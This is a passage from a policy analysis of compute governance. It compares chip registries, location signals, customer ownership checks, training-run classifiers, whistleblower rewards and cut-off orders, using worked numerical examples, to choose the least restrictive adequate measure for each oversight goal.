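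At a 2021 hearing of the Bundestag, the German parliament, an expert described a double test proposed by the legal scholar Alexander Roßnagel. The state would first ask whether the new measure is proportionate, and then whether all surveillance combined is still proportionate. The second question is hard to answer without a limit on total surveillance. Roßnagel and colleagues write in *Einführung einer Überwachungsgesamtrechnung* that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court hinted at such a limit in its 2010 judgment on telecommunications data but didn't set one.

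A ceiling would also require deciding which measure to drop when the total is too high. If the newest is always dropped, the outcome depends on the order in which a government legislated. A customer file adopted in 2026 would be kept over a milder job log proposed in 2028. It would make more sense to drop the measure that contributes least to the goal relative to its burden, even if it is the oldest.

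Limits on sharing can keep the total down without abolishing any measure. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 26 April 2022*, the same court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, accepted that domestic intelligence services may work under modified thresholds for surveillance because they lack the police's powers to act on what they find. In return, they must meet strict requirements when they pass on personal data. By the same logic, an office that keeps a chip registry but has no power to stop a chip might be allowed to hold more information than a licensing office, as long as strict limits apply to sharing it.

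That separation matters most when one of the measures can halt work. A licensing office knows who owns the chips but not who rents them. Whoever keeps the customer file has the renters' names but can't stop a job in progress. An official with access to both could single out our firm and let its licences lapse. Baker and colleagues urge caution with any verification tool that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action.

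### When two mild measures replace a severe one

Krawec describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency compares what states declare with what its inspectors find and with open sources such as news reports and scientific articles, and credits this cross-checking with making the system work. A ban on all combinations of measures would rule out such cross-checking, and might push governments towards a single measure severe enough to work alone.

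If one measure detects a share d₁ of violations and another independently detects a share d₂, together they detect

1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂).

In the earlier example, coarse classification detected 60 per cent of 30 undeclared runs, or 18. Suppose the government also protects and pays whistleblowers, and insiders independently report 40 per cent of the runs. Together, the two measures would detect 1 − 0.4 × 0.6, or 76 per cent, about 23 runs. Fine classification detected 24, but it required keeping detailed recordings of every large job. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, though they warn that the results depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

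The formula fails if the same trick defeats both measures. Developers who disguise their runs well may also choose their staff carefully. If insiders reported only one in ten of the runs that the classifier missed, the total would be about 19 instead of 23. Combining a size threshold for customer checks with a size filter for classification is even worse, because a developer can escape both by splitting a run into small jobs. The strengths of one method can cover the gaps in another, as Wasil and colleagues hope, only if the two methods miss different runs.

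Some combinations of mild measures also stop too few diversions. Using totals to choose which sites to inspect raised the number stopped from 2 to 5, while timed signals stopped 11.

Sometimes a regulator needs the result of a comparison but not the files. Harack and colleagues describe a data centre that both parties to an agreement would build and secure together, and that neither could look inside. With the three files in our example, it would work roughly as follows.

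1. The registry office, the provider and the keeper of the job log each publish a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them.
2. They send encrypted copies to the shared facility, which checks them against the commitments, so nobody can swap in a different file.
3. The facility runs one agreed question, such as whether any barred company used more than the permitted amount of compute.
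4. Only the answer comes out, with a name attached if the answer is yes.

Harack argues in *AI Verification* (2026) that such tools could make AI governance credible without exposing state or company secrets. This has not yet been achieved, because the facility must be secure against the states that use it. A single government could get part of the benefit sooner by keeping the files in separate offices and having a judge approve each link between them.

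These examples suggest a rule for deciding whether a combination is an improvement.

1. Rate the combination as one measure. Assume that anyone who can read one of the files can read them all, unless law and technology keep them apart and somebody checks that they do.
2. Estimate what the parts achieve together, allowing for tricks that defeat more than one of them.
3. Take away each part in turn. If the others still reach the goal, leave that part out.
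4. Compare the remainder with the best single measure. It is a milder substitute if it dominates that measure, or if the regulator can name the extra burden and defend it.

Coarse classification combined with whistleblowers passes if the goal is to detect three-quarters of the undeclared runs on rented chips and insiders report as many runs as the example assumes. Neither measure detects that share alone, and together they avoid the detailed recordings. The regulator would have to justify the extra burden of insiders' reports, which may contain secrets and need a confidential channel.

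The joined registry, customer file and job log pass the fourth step when compared with content inspection, because they reveal no code or data and rate no worse on any other dimension. But they fail the third step. A regulator can ask the provider who is behind a suspicious run on rented chips, and the provider already knows the address, so the registry only adds the ability to look up everyone else.

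## The least restrictive adequate measure for each goal

To answer honestly, a government has to decide what counts as adequate before it compares measures. The thresholds below are judgements, and a legislature could set them higher or lower. Most of the figures continue the invented examples used so far.

Three options outside the five measures also count as available alternatives: whistleblower rewards, reports by AI developers themselves, and orders requiring a provider to cut off one customer. They count because a legislature could adopt any of them by ordinary law.

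### Chips in barred places

A reasonable standard is that a measure should detect, within three months, at least half of the diversions that a rule on new exports can reach. In the earlier example, the rule could reach 56 of 100 planned diversions, so a measure has to detect at least 28. A registry alone detects almost none. Random visits to 15 per cent of sites detect about 8, and visits guided by gaps in the totals detect about 19. Timed signals detect about 45.

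Inspectors could meet the bar by visiting more sites. Suppose 400 sites abroad are supposed to hold controlled chips. To find half of the empty ones each quarter, inspectors would have to visit 200 sites a quarter, or 800 a year. If a team of two can visit 50 sites a year, that takes 32 inspectors, over three times the extra staff that the Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act to require for all its work. The number would also grow with every new data centre. Inspections probably can't keep up even now, so it seems wrong to start with random inspections and hold signals in reserve until inspections fall behind. CSET also puts signals first.

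But signals aren't the least intrusive option for every owner. A company that keeps its chips off the internet for security may prefer four surprise visits a year to new software on every chip. Neither method is less intrusive in every way, so the owner should choose, as long as either choice would reveal missing chips within three months. Owners who chose inspections would have to pay for a visit every quarter, so most would probably choose signals, which would leave inspectors free to handle offline sites and failed checks. Large companies with a good record could still attest to their own chips.

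Rewards for whistleblowers are milder still, because they impose nothing on an owner who obeys the law. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fine the government collects. Foreigners could claim rewards too, which matters because the people who see chips leave a warehouse often work in Malaysia or Singapore. Informants could report anonymously, though they might have to identify themselves to be paid. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, to open an investigation. A whistleblower who was sacked could seek reinstatement and double back pay, but only by suing in an American court, which may not help workers abroad much.

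Paying informants a share of the fine gives them little reason to report smuggling through shell companies. A $50 million fine on an established distributor would earn the informant $5 million to $15 million, but a shell company that disappears pays no fine, so the informant gets nothing. A guaranteed minimum award would give people a reason to report shell companies as well.

Guided inspections miss 37 of the 56 diversions. If insiders seeking rewards reported nine of those, about a quarter, the two measures together would reach the bar and no owner would need tracking software. Nobody knows whether insiders would report that many, because the reward programme doesn't exist yet. The Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner announced on 22 May that the Senate had unanimously passed the bill to create it (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026).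 A House committee had reported its own version on 22 April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), which in June showed no vote by the full House. In December Eastland did not name the bill among the three that congressional leaders had cleared for the defence package.

If Congress passed both bills at the same time, Commerce could get evidence from the reward programme before the tracking duty began. It would have to start the programme within 120 days but would have a year to write the final rule on location checks, which leaves about eight months to count credible reports. Investigations take longer than that, so the count would be only a first indication. Still, it would be odd to require new software on hundreds of thousands of chips without considering the count.

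Even location signals stopped only 11 diversions in the example, because the chips had usually gone by the time anyone looked. This is a good reason to spend more on prosecutions and to refuse the next licence faster, but not to prefer random inspections, which find fewer missing chips and leave the government with the same problem afterwards.

### Barred customers

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has described the aim of its November 2026 rule in two ways. BIS announced the rule as a way to ensure that nobody can get round existing restrictions, which no measure can fully achieve. In the rule's summary, it describes the aim as undermining barred companies' ability to train advanced models, which a measure can partly achieve. A workable standard would be for providers to recognise at least half of the large rentals that barred companies attempt at covered data centres.

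Registries, totals and classifiers fail because none of them shows who owns a customer. An on-chip licence could block a barred company only by also blocking everyone else who shares the hardware, and someone would still have to identify the company.

Orders about named parties are a serious alternative. BIS can already require a licence by notifying a supplier that particular items present an unacceptable risk of reaching a restricted data centre (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). With such notices, the government does the investigating and no other customer has to produce documents. But officials can name only companies they have already identified, and shell companies are used to avoid identification. Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List for about a year after the investigation began. Notices are therefore not adequate by themselves, and ownership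 checks are the least restrictive measure that could be.

The checks can be narrower. Because the limit of about 758 H100s applies to all barred companies at a site together, a data centre has to ask every customer about its owners. If the rule exempted customers with fewer than 75 H100s, at least eleven barred companies would have to share a site before they could exceed the limit unnoticed. Even then, they would have to pool their chips to train anything large. The exemption would spare most small firms and serve the goal almost as well. Providers would still have to check whether several small accounts belong to one customer.

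Lawyers also differ over who is barred. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the bar covers companies owned or controlled by people in China or another listed country. Katten describes a test based on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. On the broader reading, the Shenzhen investor's 30 per cent share could bar our firm if it gave her control. The official summary supports the narrower reading, because it requires checks on ownership but restricts companies by headquarters. The narrower reading is also less restrictive, so BIS should confirm it in the final text.

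Past export controls give some reason to doubt how much the checks will achieve. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that after Washington tightened controls on chip exports to China, demand for the chips fell there and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres and sold the computing back to Chinese customers. Those customers may now move again, to data centres in the United States or to chips outside American control. If they end up with slower chips, the rule will still have made training harder for them, which is the government's stated aim. But it will have achieved very little if they move to American data centres, so the checks ought to cover those before becoming any stricter abroad.

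The other doubt is whether providers can recognise barred renters who use shell companies. In the earlier example, providers recognised half of the barred renters, which just meets the threshold, but only a fifth when the shell companies were better. Officials could measure the recognition rate by setting up their own shell companies and trying to rent chips. If providers missed most of them, the next step would be to examine the largest customers more closely, for instance by checking where their money comes from and whether they have a real office.

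WilmerHale questions the legal basis, which may soon be firmer. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act, one of the three bills in the defence package, includes provisions to keep Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. The bill could also limit what the government does with the customer files.

### The total amount of compute

A total within 10 per cent of the truth is good enough for planning and for avoiding false alarms about a rival's strength. Registries, customer files and classifiers could all contribute to it, but they collect names or signals that aren't needed to calculate it.

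One option milder than reporting is to use estimates from public information, which Sastry and colleagues put first on their list of ways to see what AI developers can do. Such estimates burden nobody, but cloud companies publish so little that the error is likely to be well above 10 per cent.

Shipment records are more promising. BIS will learn from licence applications and monthly reports of nearly every lawful delivery of covered chips to the five countries in the November rule, which include Malaysia. According to *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, the reports cover the product, its TPP, the quantity, the date, the destination, and the parties and their ultimate parents. BIS could therefore give Malaysia one number a quarter without naming any companies, and no Malaysian operator would have to file anything.

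Shipment records leave out chips that arrived before the records began. Suppose a country has about 200,000 of these chips, but that estimate could be off by 40,000. If the country imports a known 120,000 more in a year and loses none, the possible error is 40,000 in 320,000, or 12.5 per cent. After another such year, it is about 9 per cent. Shipment records would meet the accuracy standard in two years, and a single count of the existing chips would meet it immediately.

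A confidential annual count from each large site is therefore the least restrictive measure that a country can rely on without depending on Washington. It is less intrusive than the quarterly totals considered earlier, and officials could drop it if shipment records proved accurate. Malaysia's plan to use its new disclosures to learn about Chinese customers goes beyond this goal and would need a separate justification.

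A company with a secret cluster won't report it, register the chips or name its customers. Requiring more detail from companies that do report wouldn't reveal the cluster, but comparing reports with chip shipments and electricity use might.

### Undeclared training runs on rented chips

This goal needs the most discussion because the possible measures range from a form that developers fill in themselves to officials reading their code. It also has two parts, since some developers rent their chips and others own them. For rented chips, the analysis makes the following assumptions for one year.

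- Developers plan 100 large training runs that they should declare but don't. They would do 40 on rented chips and 60 on their own.
- Providers also run 960 lawful jobs of the same size, such as chatbots and scientific simulations, each for a different customer.
- Once providers start monitoring, a quarter of the 40 hidden runs move to chips outside the scheme, which leaves 30. If officials read content, half move and 20 are left.
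- With disguises, coarse classification catches 60 per cent of the remaining runs and fine classification 80 per cent. Each wrongly flags 1 per cent of lawful jobs.
- The regulator can properly examine 100 cases a year, and an examination always settles what a job was.

The bar is to find 20 of the 40 hidden runs while they are still going on.

| Option | Hidden runs found | Lawful customers named to the regulator | Lawful customers whose jobs someone analyses |
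|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations by developers only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size reports from providers | 3 | 960 | 0 |
| Coarse classification | 18 | At most 10 | 960 |
| Coarse classification and whistleblower rewards | 20 to 23 | At most 10, plus any in false tips | 960 |
| Fine classification | 24 | At most 10 | 960, in detail |
| Content inspection | 20, with about ten times the staff | 960 | 960, including code and data |

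Declarations reveal none of the 100 because the example counts only developers who ignore the duty to declare. A government still needs that duty, since without it no run would count as undeclared.

Size reports do surprisingly badly. The provider tells the regulator about every customer whose job is large enough to be a training run, so the file includes all 30 remaining runs. But it lists 990 customers, and if the regulator examines 100 at random, it finds about 3 of the hidden runs. The provider has also given the regulator the names and rental sizes of 960 companies that did nothing wrong. Classifying the reported jobs afterwards would find more of the runs, but the regulator would already have those 960 names.

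So the provider should keep the size test, then run the coarse classifier and pass on only the alarms that customers can't explain. This finds 18 hidden runs and troubles about 10 lawful customers.

Coarse classification would find 18 runs, two short of the target. Fine classification would meet the target, but providers would have to keep detailed recordings of 960 lawful jobs. Rewarding insiders for reporting is less restrictive, and they would need to report only two of the 12 runs that coarse classification misses. At the 40 per cent reporting rate assumed earlier, the total would be about 23. On these assumptions, coarse classification with rewards is therefore the least restrictive adequate measure.

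The Senate's whistleblower bill would not provide those rewards, because it covers only violations of export law. Its process would also be too slow for our firm's 90-day run. Employees who do compliance or internal audits generally can't claim an award until 120 days after they raised the matter inside the company, and Commerce then has up to 60 days to assess their report. The bill lets these employees claim earlier if the company obstructs an investigation or if reporting is needed to prevent significant financial harm, but it has no exception for danger to life. A law on undeclared runs should include that exception and require a first assessment within days.

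### What would reverse the choice

| Changed assumption | New choice |
|---|---|
| There are at most 120 lawful jobs of this size, instead of 960 | Size reports alone |
| The coarse classifier catches at least two-thirds of the remaining runs, instead of 60 per cent | Coarse classification without rewards |
| Insiders report fewer than one in six of the runs that the classifier misses | Fine classification |
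| More than half of the 40 hidden runs move elsewhere | No measure at the provider reaches the bar |

With 120 lawful jobs and 30 hidden runs, the regulator would receive 150 names, and by examining 100 of them it would find 20 of the runs, without anyone having to record a signal. The very top of the market probably looks like this, because renting enough H100s for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost almost $400 million at the 2023 price, and few customers can pay that. For runs of that size, governments could require size reports without classification. For runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, there are likely to be too many lawful customers for size reports alone to work.

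The classifier's figure could be too high or too low. In the hardest of Rahman and Tajdari's tests, detection ranged from 43 to 87 per cent. At 87 per cent, the government wouldn't need rewards. At 43 per cent, it would find about 13 runs, and insiders would have to report roughly two in five of the others, which is a lot to expect. Before writing the rule, a regulator could narrow the range by paying experts to disguise training runs on real clusters and counting how many the providers catch.

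The least restrictive adequate measure also depends on how many of the 40 runs the government wants to detect. Coarse classification would be enough for 16. For 24, insiders would have to report half of the missed runs, and a court might accept fine classification.

Of the 100 runs, 60 are on developers' own chips, where a provider's classifier finds nothing. This weakens the answer a security agency might give, that providers should use the best classifier available because one missed run could be the one that matters. That would be a strong argument if the government watched every other route equally closely. As Justice Abella's dissent suggests, a government that leaves those 60 runs uncovered has trouble showing that it needs detailed recordings of 960 lawful jobs to find a few more.

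### Undeclared runs on a developer's own chips

For these 60 runs, the mildest option is to ask the developer to report its training compute. Sastry and colleagues propose such reports from both AI developers and cloud providers. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training compute has crossed or will cross 10²⁵ FLOP.

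A developer that wants to hide a run will leave it out of its reports. The regulator can make that harder by asking the developer to account for all its compute. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s, which provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. It reports 130 million for serving users, 50 million for declared training, and 20 million lost to repairs and idle time. The company would have to explain the remaining 16 million, which is about one and a half times what our firm's run used.

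The company could lie and add the 16 million to its figure for serving users, but a senior person would have to sign the false statement, and many engineers would know it was false. A law could protect and reward them for reporting it. The account reveals less than a classifier does and applies only to the few companies with clusters of that size.

Finding 30 of the 60 runs this way is a lot to hope for, because it would depend almost entirely on insiders. The alternatives are power sensors at the site or counters that the owner can't tamper with, which researchers have yet to test on clusters of thousands of chips. So no measure that is ready today clearly meets this goal. The accounts and the whistleblower protection place little burden on lawful developers, so they are worth adopting while field trials test whether sensors would do better.

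### Cutting off a customer without a switch in the chip

Finding a run is useful only if somebody can stop it. For rented chips, a government could order the provider to suspend the customer, which would have the same effect as refusing to renew a chip licence. Providers can already close accounts, so this needs no new hardware.

The order is also much less intrusive. It applies to one customer, for a stated reason, and a judge can review it. It involves no key that could be stolen, and other customers' jobs continue. Our firm pays $672,000 a day at $5.60 per chip-hour, so a mistaken order that stopped its work for three days would still cost it about $2 million in rent. The order should therefore lapse after a few days unless a judge confirms it, the provider should keep a saved copy of the run, and the government should pay if the order was wrong.

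BIS's notices to single parties come close to this, but they don't directly suspend an account. A government that wants to suspend accounts quickly would need a clearer power to do so.

An order telling a cloud provider to stop a dangerous run fails if the developer owns the chips, if the provider ignores the order, or if the data centre is in a country that won't enforce it. An on-chip licence could work in those cases. The need to stop dangerous runs at commercial clouds therefore doesn't justify requiring a licence on every chip. A government would have to show that runs beyond the reach of such orders are common enough to justify the requirement, and limit it to chips that are likely to end up beyond that reach.

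### Harmful use of rented compute

When someone has used rented servers for an attack, police want the attacker's name. If an adequate measure must provide the name in at least half of all cases, no measure is adequate. In the earlier example, identity checks on every foreign customer gave police the name in 14 cases out of 100, and checks on very large customers did so in at most 2.

Police can already ask a court to open the records that providers keep. Suppose payment details and log-in records reveal the attacker's true name in 10 attacks out of 100. The broad identity rule would then identify only four more attackers, because some would move elsewhere and most of the others would give false documents. If police act on half of the cases in which they have a name, the rule would lead to action in two more cases a year. Keeping files on millions of lawful customers is a large intrusion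 for that gain.

A less demanding standard makes more sense. After an attack, police should be able to have the provider preserve its records within hours, use a court order to get the customer information it already holds soon afterwards, and have the account suspended. This requires staff who are available at night and judges who can rule quickly, but it doesn't require collecting new information about anyone.

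The reason for the 2024 proposal was that attackers change servers so fast that they may have left before the court order arrives. But identity records don't help police find attackers any sooner if they signed up with stolen passports, while a quick preservation order at least keeps evidence from being lost. If attackers concentrate on certain products, such as servers that anyone can rent by the hour with a prepaid card, identity checks on those products would be the next measure to try.

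Compute oversight can't prevent most small-scale harm because it takes so little compute. Running a finished model on eight H100s for a day uses 192 chip-hours and costs about $1,100. Our firm's run is more than 50,000 times as large. A threshold low enough to cover the eight chips would also cover university courses, small start-ups and hobbyists, and a harmful job may produce the same signals as a lawful one. The user may not need to rent chips, because a good home computer can run smaller models and a chatbot company will run larger ones for a monthly fee.

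Sastry and colleagues accept this, and expect governments to need other tools for small uses of compute with major risks, such as specialised military AI. Those tools include safeguards in the models, better security for likely targets, and ordinary police work. A government that lowered its compute thresholds to make up for weak safeguards, security or policing would mostly collect data about people who pose no danger.

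### Limits between rival states

Suppose two states agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The standard for an adequate verification measure should be high, because a state that complies while the other cheats could suffer an irreversible loss. Each state needs to detect a forbidden training run before the run ends.

Reports, registries and inspections at declared sites show how many chips are there but not what they compute. A state owns or controls its data centres, so no independent provider can run a classifier for the other side, and no court can order a cut-off. Rewards for whistleblowers are dangerous to accept in a country that treats informants as spies. Programmable checks might be adequate but don't exist yet, and power sensors would need inspectors at the site almost permanently. These limits support the provisional verdict that no mild measure is adequate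 for this goal and that the strong ones aren't mature.

States could instead choose a limit that mild measures can verify, such as a cap on how many chips each may keep at declared sites, where inspectors could count them. The effectiveness of this limit would then depend on how many chips a state could hide. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 1,000 hidden H100s would take eight years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so a secret cluster of that size would hardly matter. With 10,000, it would take less than ten months. A cluster of that size would draw nearly 13 megawatts at full load, excluding cooling, and the other side would have those months to notice it.

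If about 27,000 smuggled chips reached China in three months, as the reported $1 billion suggests, a single cluster of them could finish the forbidden run in under four months. A limit on declared chips therefore depends on accurate records of all other chips, and those records are poor. Sastry and colleagues also mention a joint AI project and controls that let a risky run begin only when several parties consent. Staff from both states would see what a joint project trains, but the project wouldn't rule out a secret run elsewhere.

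Counting chips may still be worth starting, to give inspectors practice and build up records. Critics of arms control often warn that a weak agreement gives false comfort, and chip counts could do the same if governments announced that inspectors had verified a limit on training. Governments should claim only that inspectors found the declared chips where the other side said they were.

### The choices in one table

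| Goal | Chosen measure | Next measure up | Evidence that would justify moving to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep chips out of barred places | Registry with a check of every site at least quarterly, by timed signals or surprise inspection as the owner prefers; attestation for trusted owners; whistleblower rewards | Renewable licences for chips sold to high-risk buyers | Checks find most missing chips, but too late to act, and independent tests show that smugglers can't defeat the licences cheaply |
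| Keep barred customers from renting compute | Ownership checks on customers with at least 75 H100s | Checks on the funding and offices of the largest customers | Officials posing as shell companies get past most providers |
| Know how much compute exists | One confidential count a year from each large site | National chip registry | Counts and shipment records differ by more than 10 per cent for two years, and nobody can explain why |
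| Detect undeclared runs on rented chips | Size filter and coarse classification at the provider, with whistleblower rewards; size reports alone for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP | Fine classification of uncertain cases | Providers miss most of the disguised runs that the regulator plants as a test, and insiders report few real ones |
| Detect undeclared runs on a developer's own chips | Declarations and accounts of all compute used, with whistleblower protection; may miss the bar | Power sensors or tamper-resistant counters at the largest clusters | A developer files a false account, and field trials succeed on clusters of thousands of chips |
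| Trace harmful use of rented compute | Existing customer records opened by court order, with quick preservation and cut-off orders | Identity checks for the products that attackers use most | A pilot gives police many true names that existing records would not have revealed |
| Hold rival states to agreed limits | None adequate for limits on training; declared chip counts with mutual inspections as a start | Sealed sensors at declared sites, and later programmable checks | Teams with a state's resources attack the equipment for a year and can't defeat it unnoticed |
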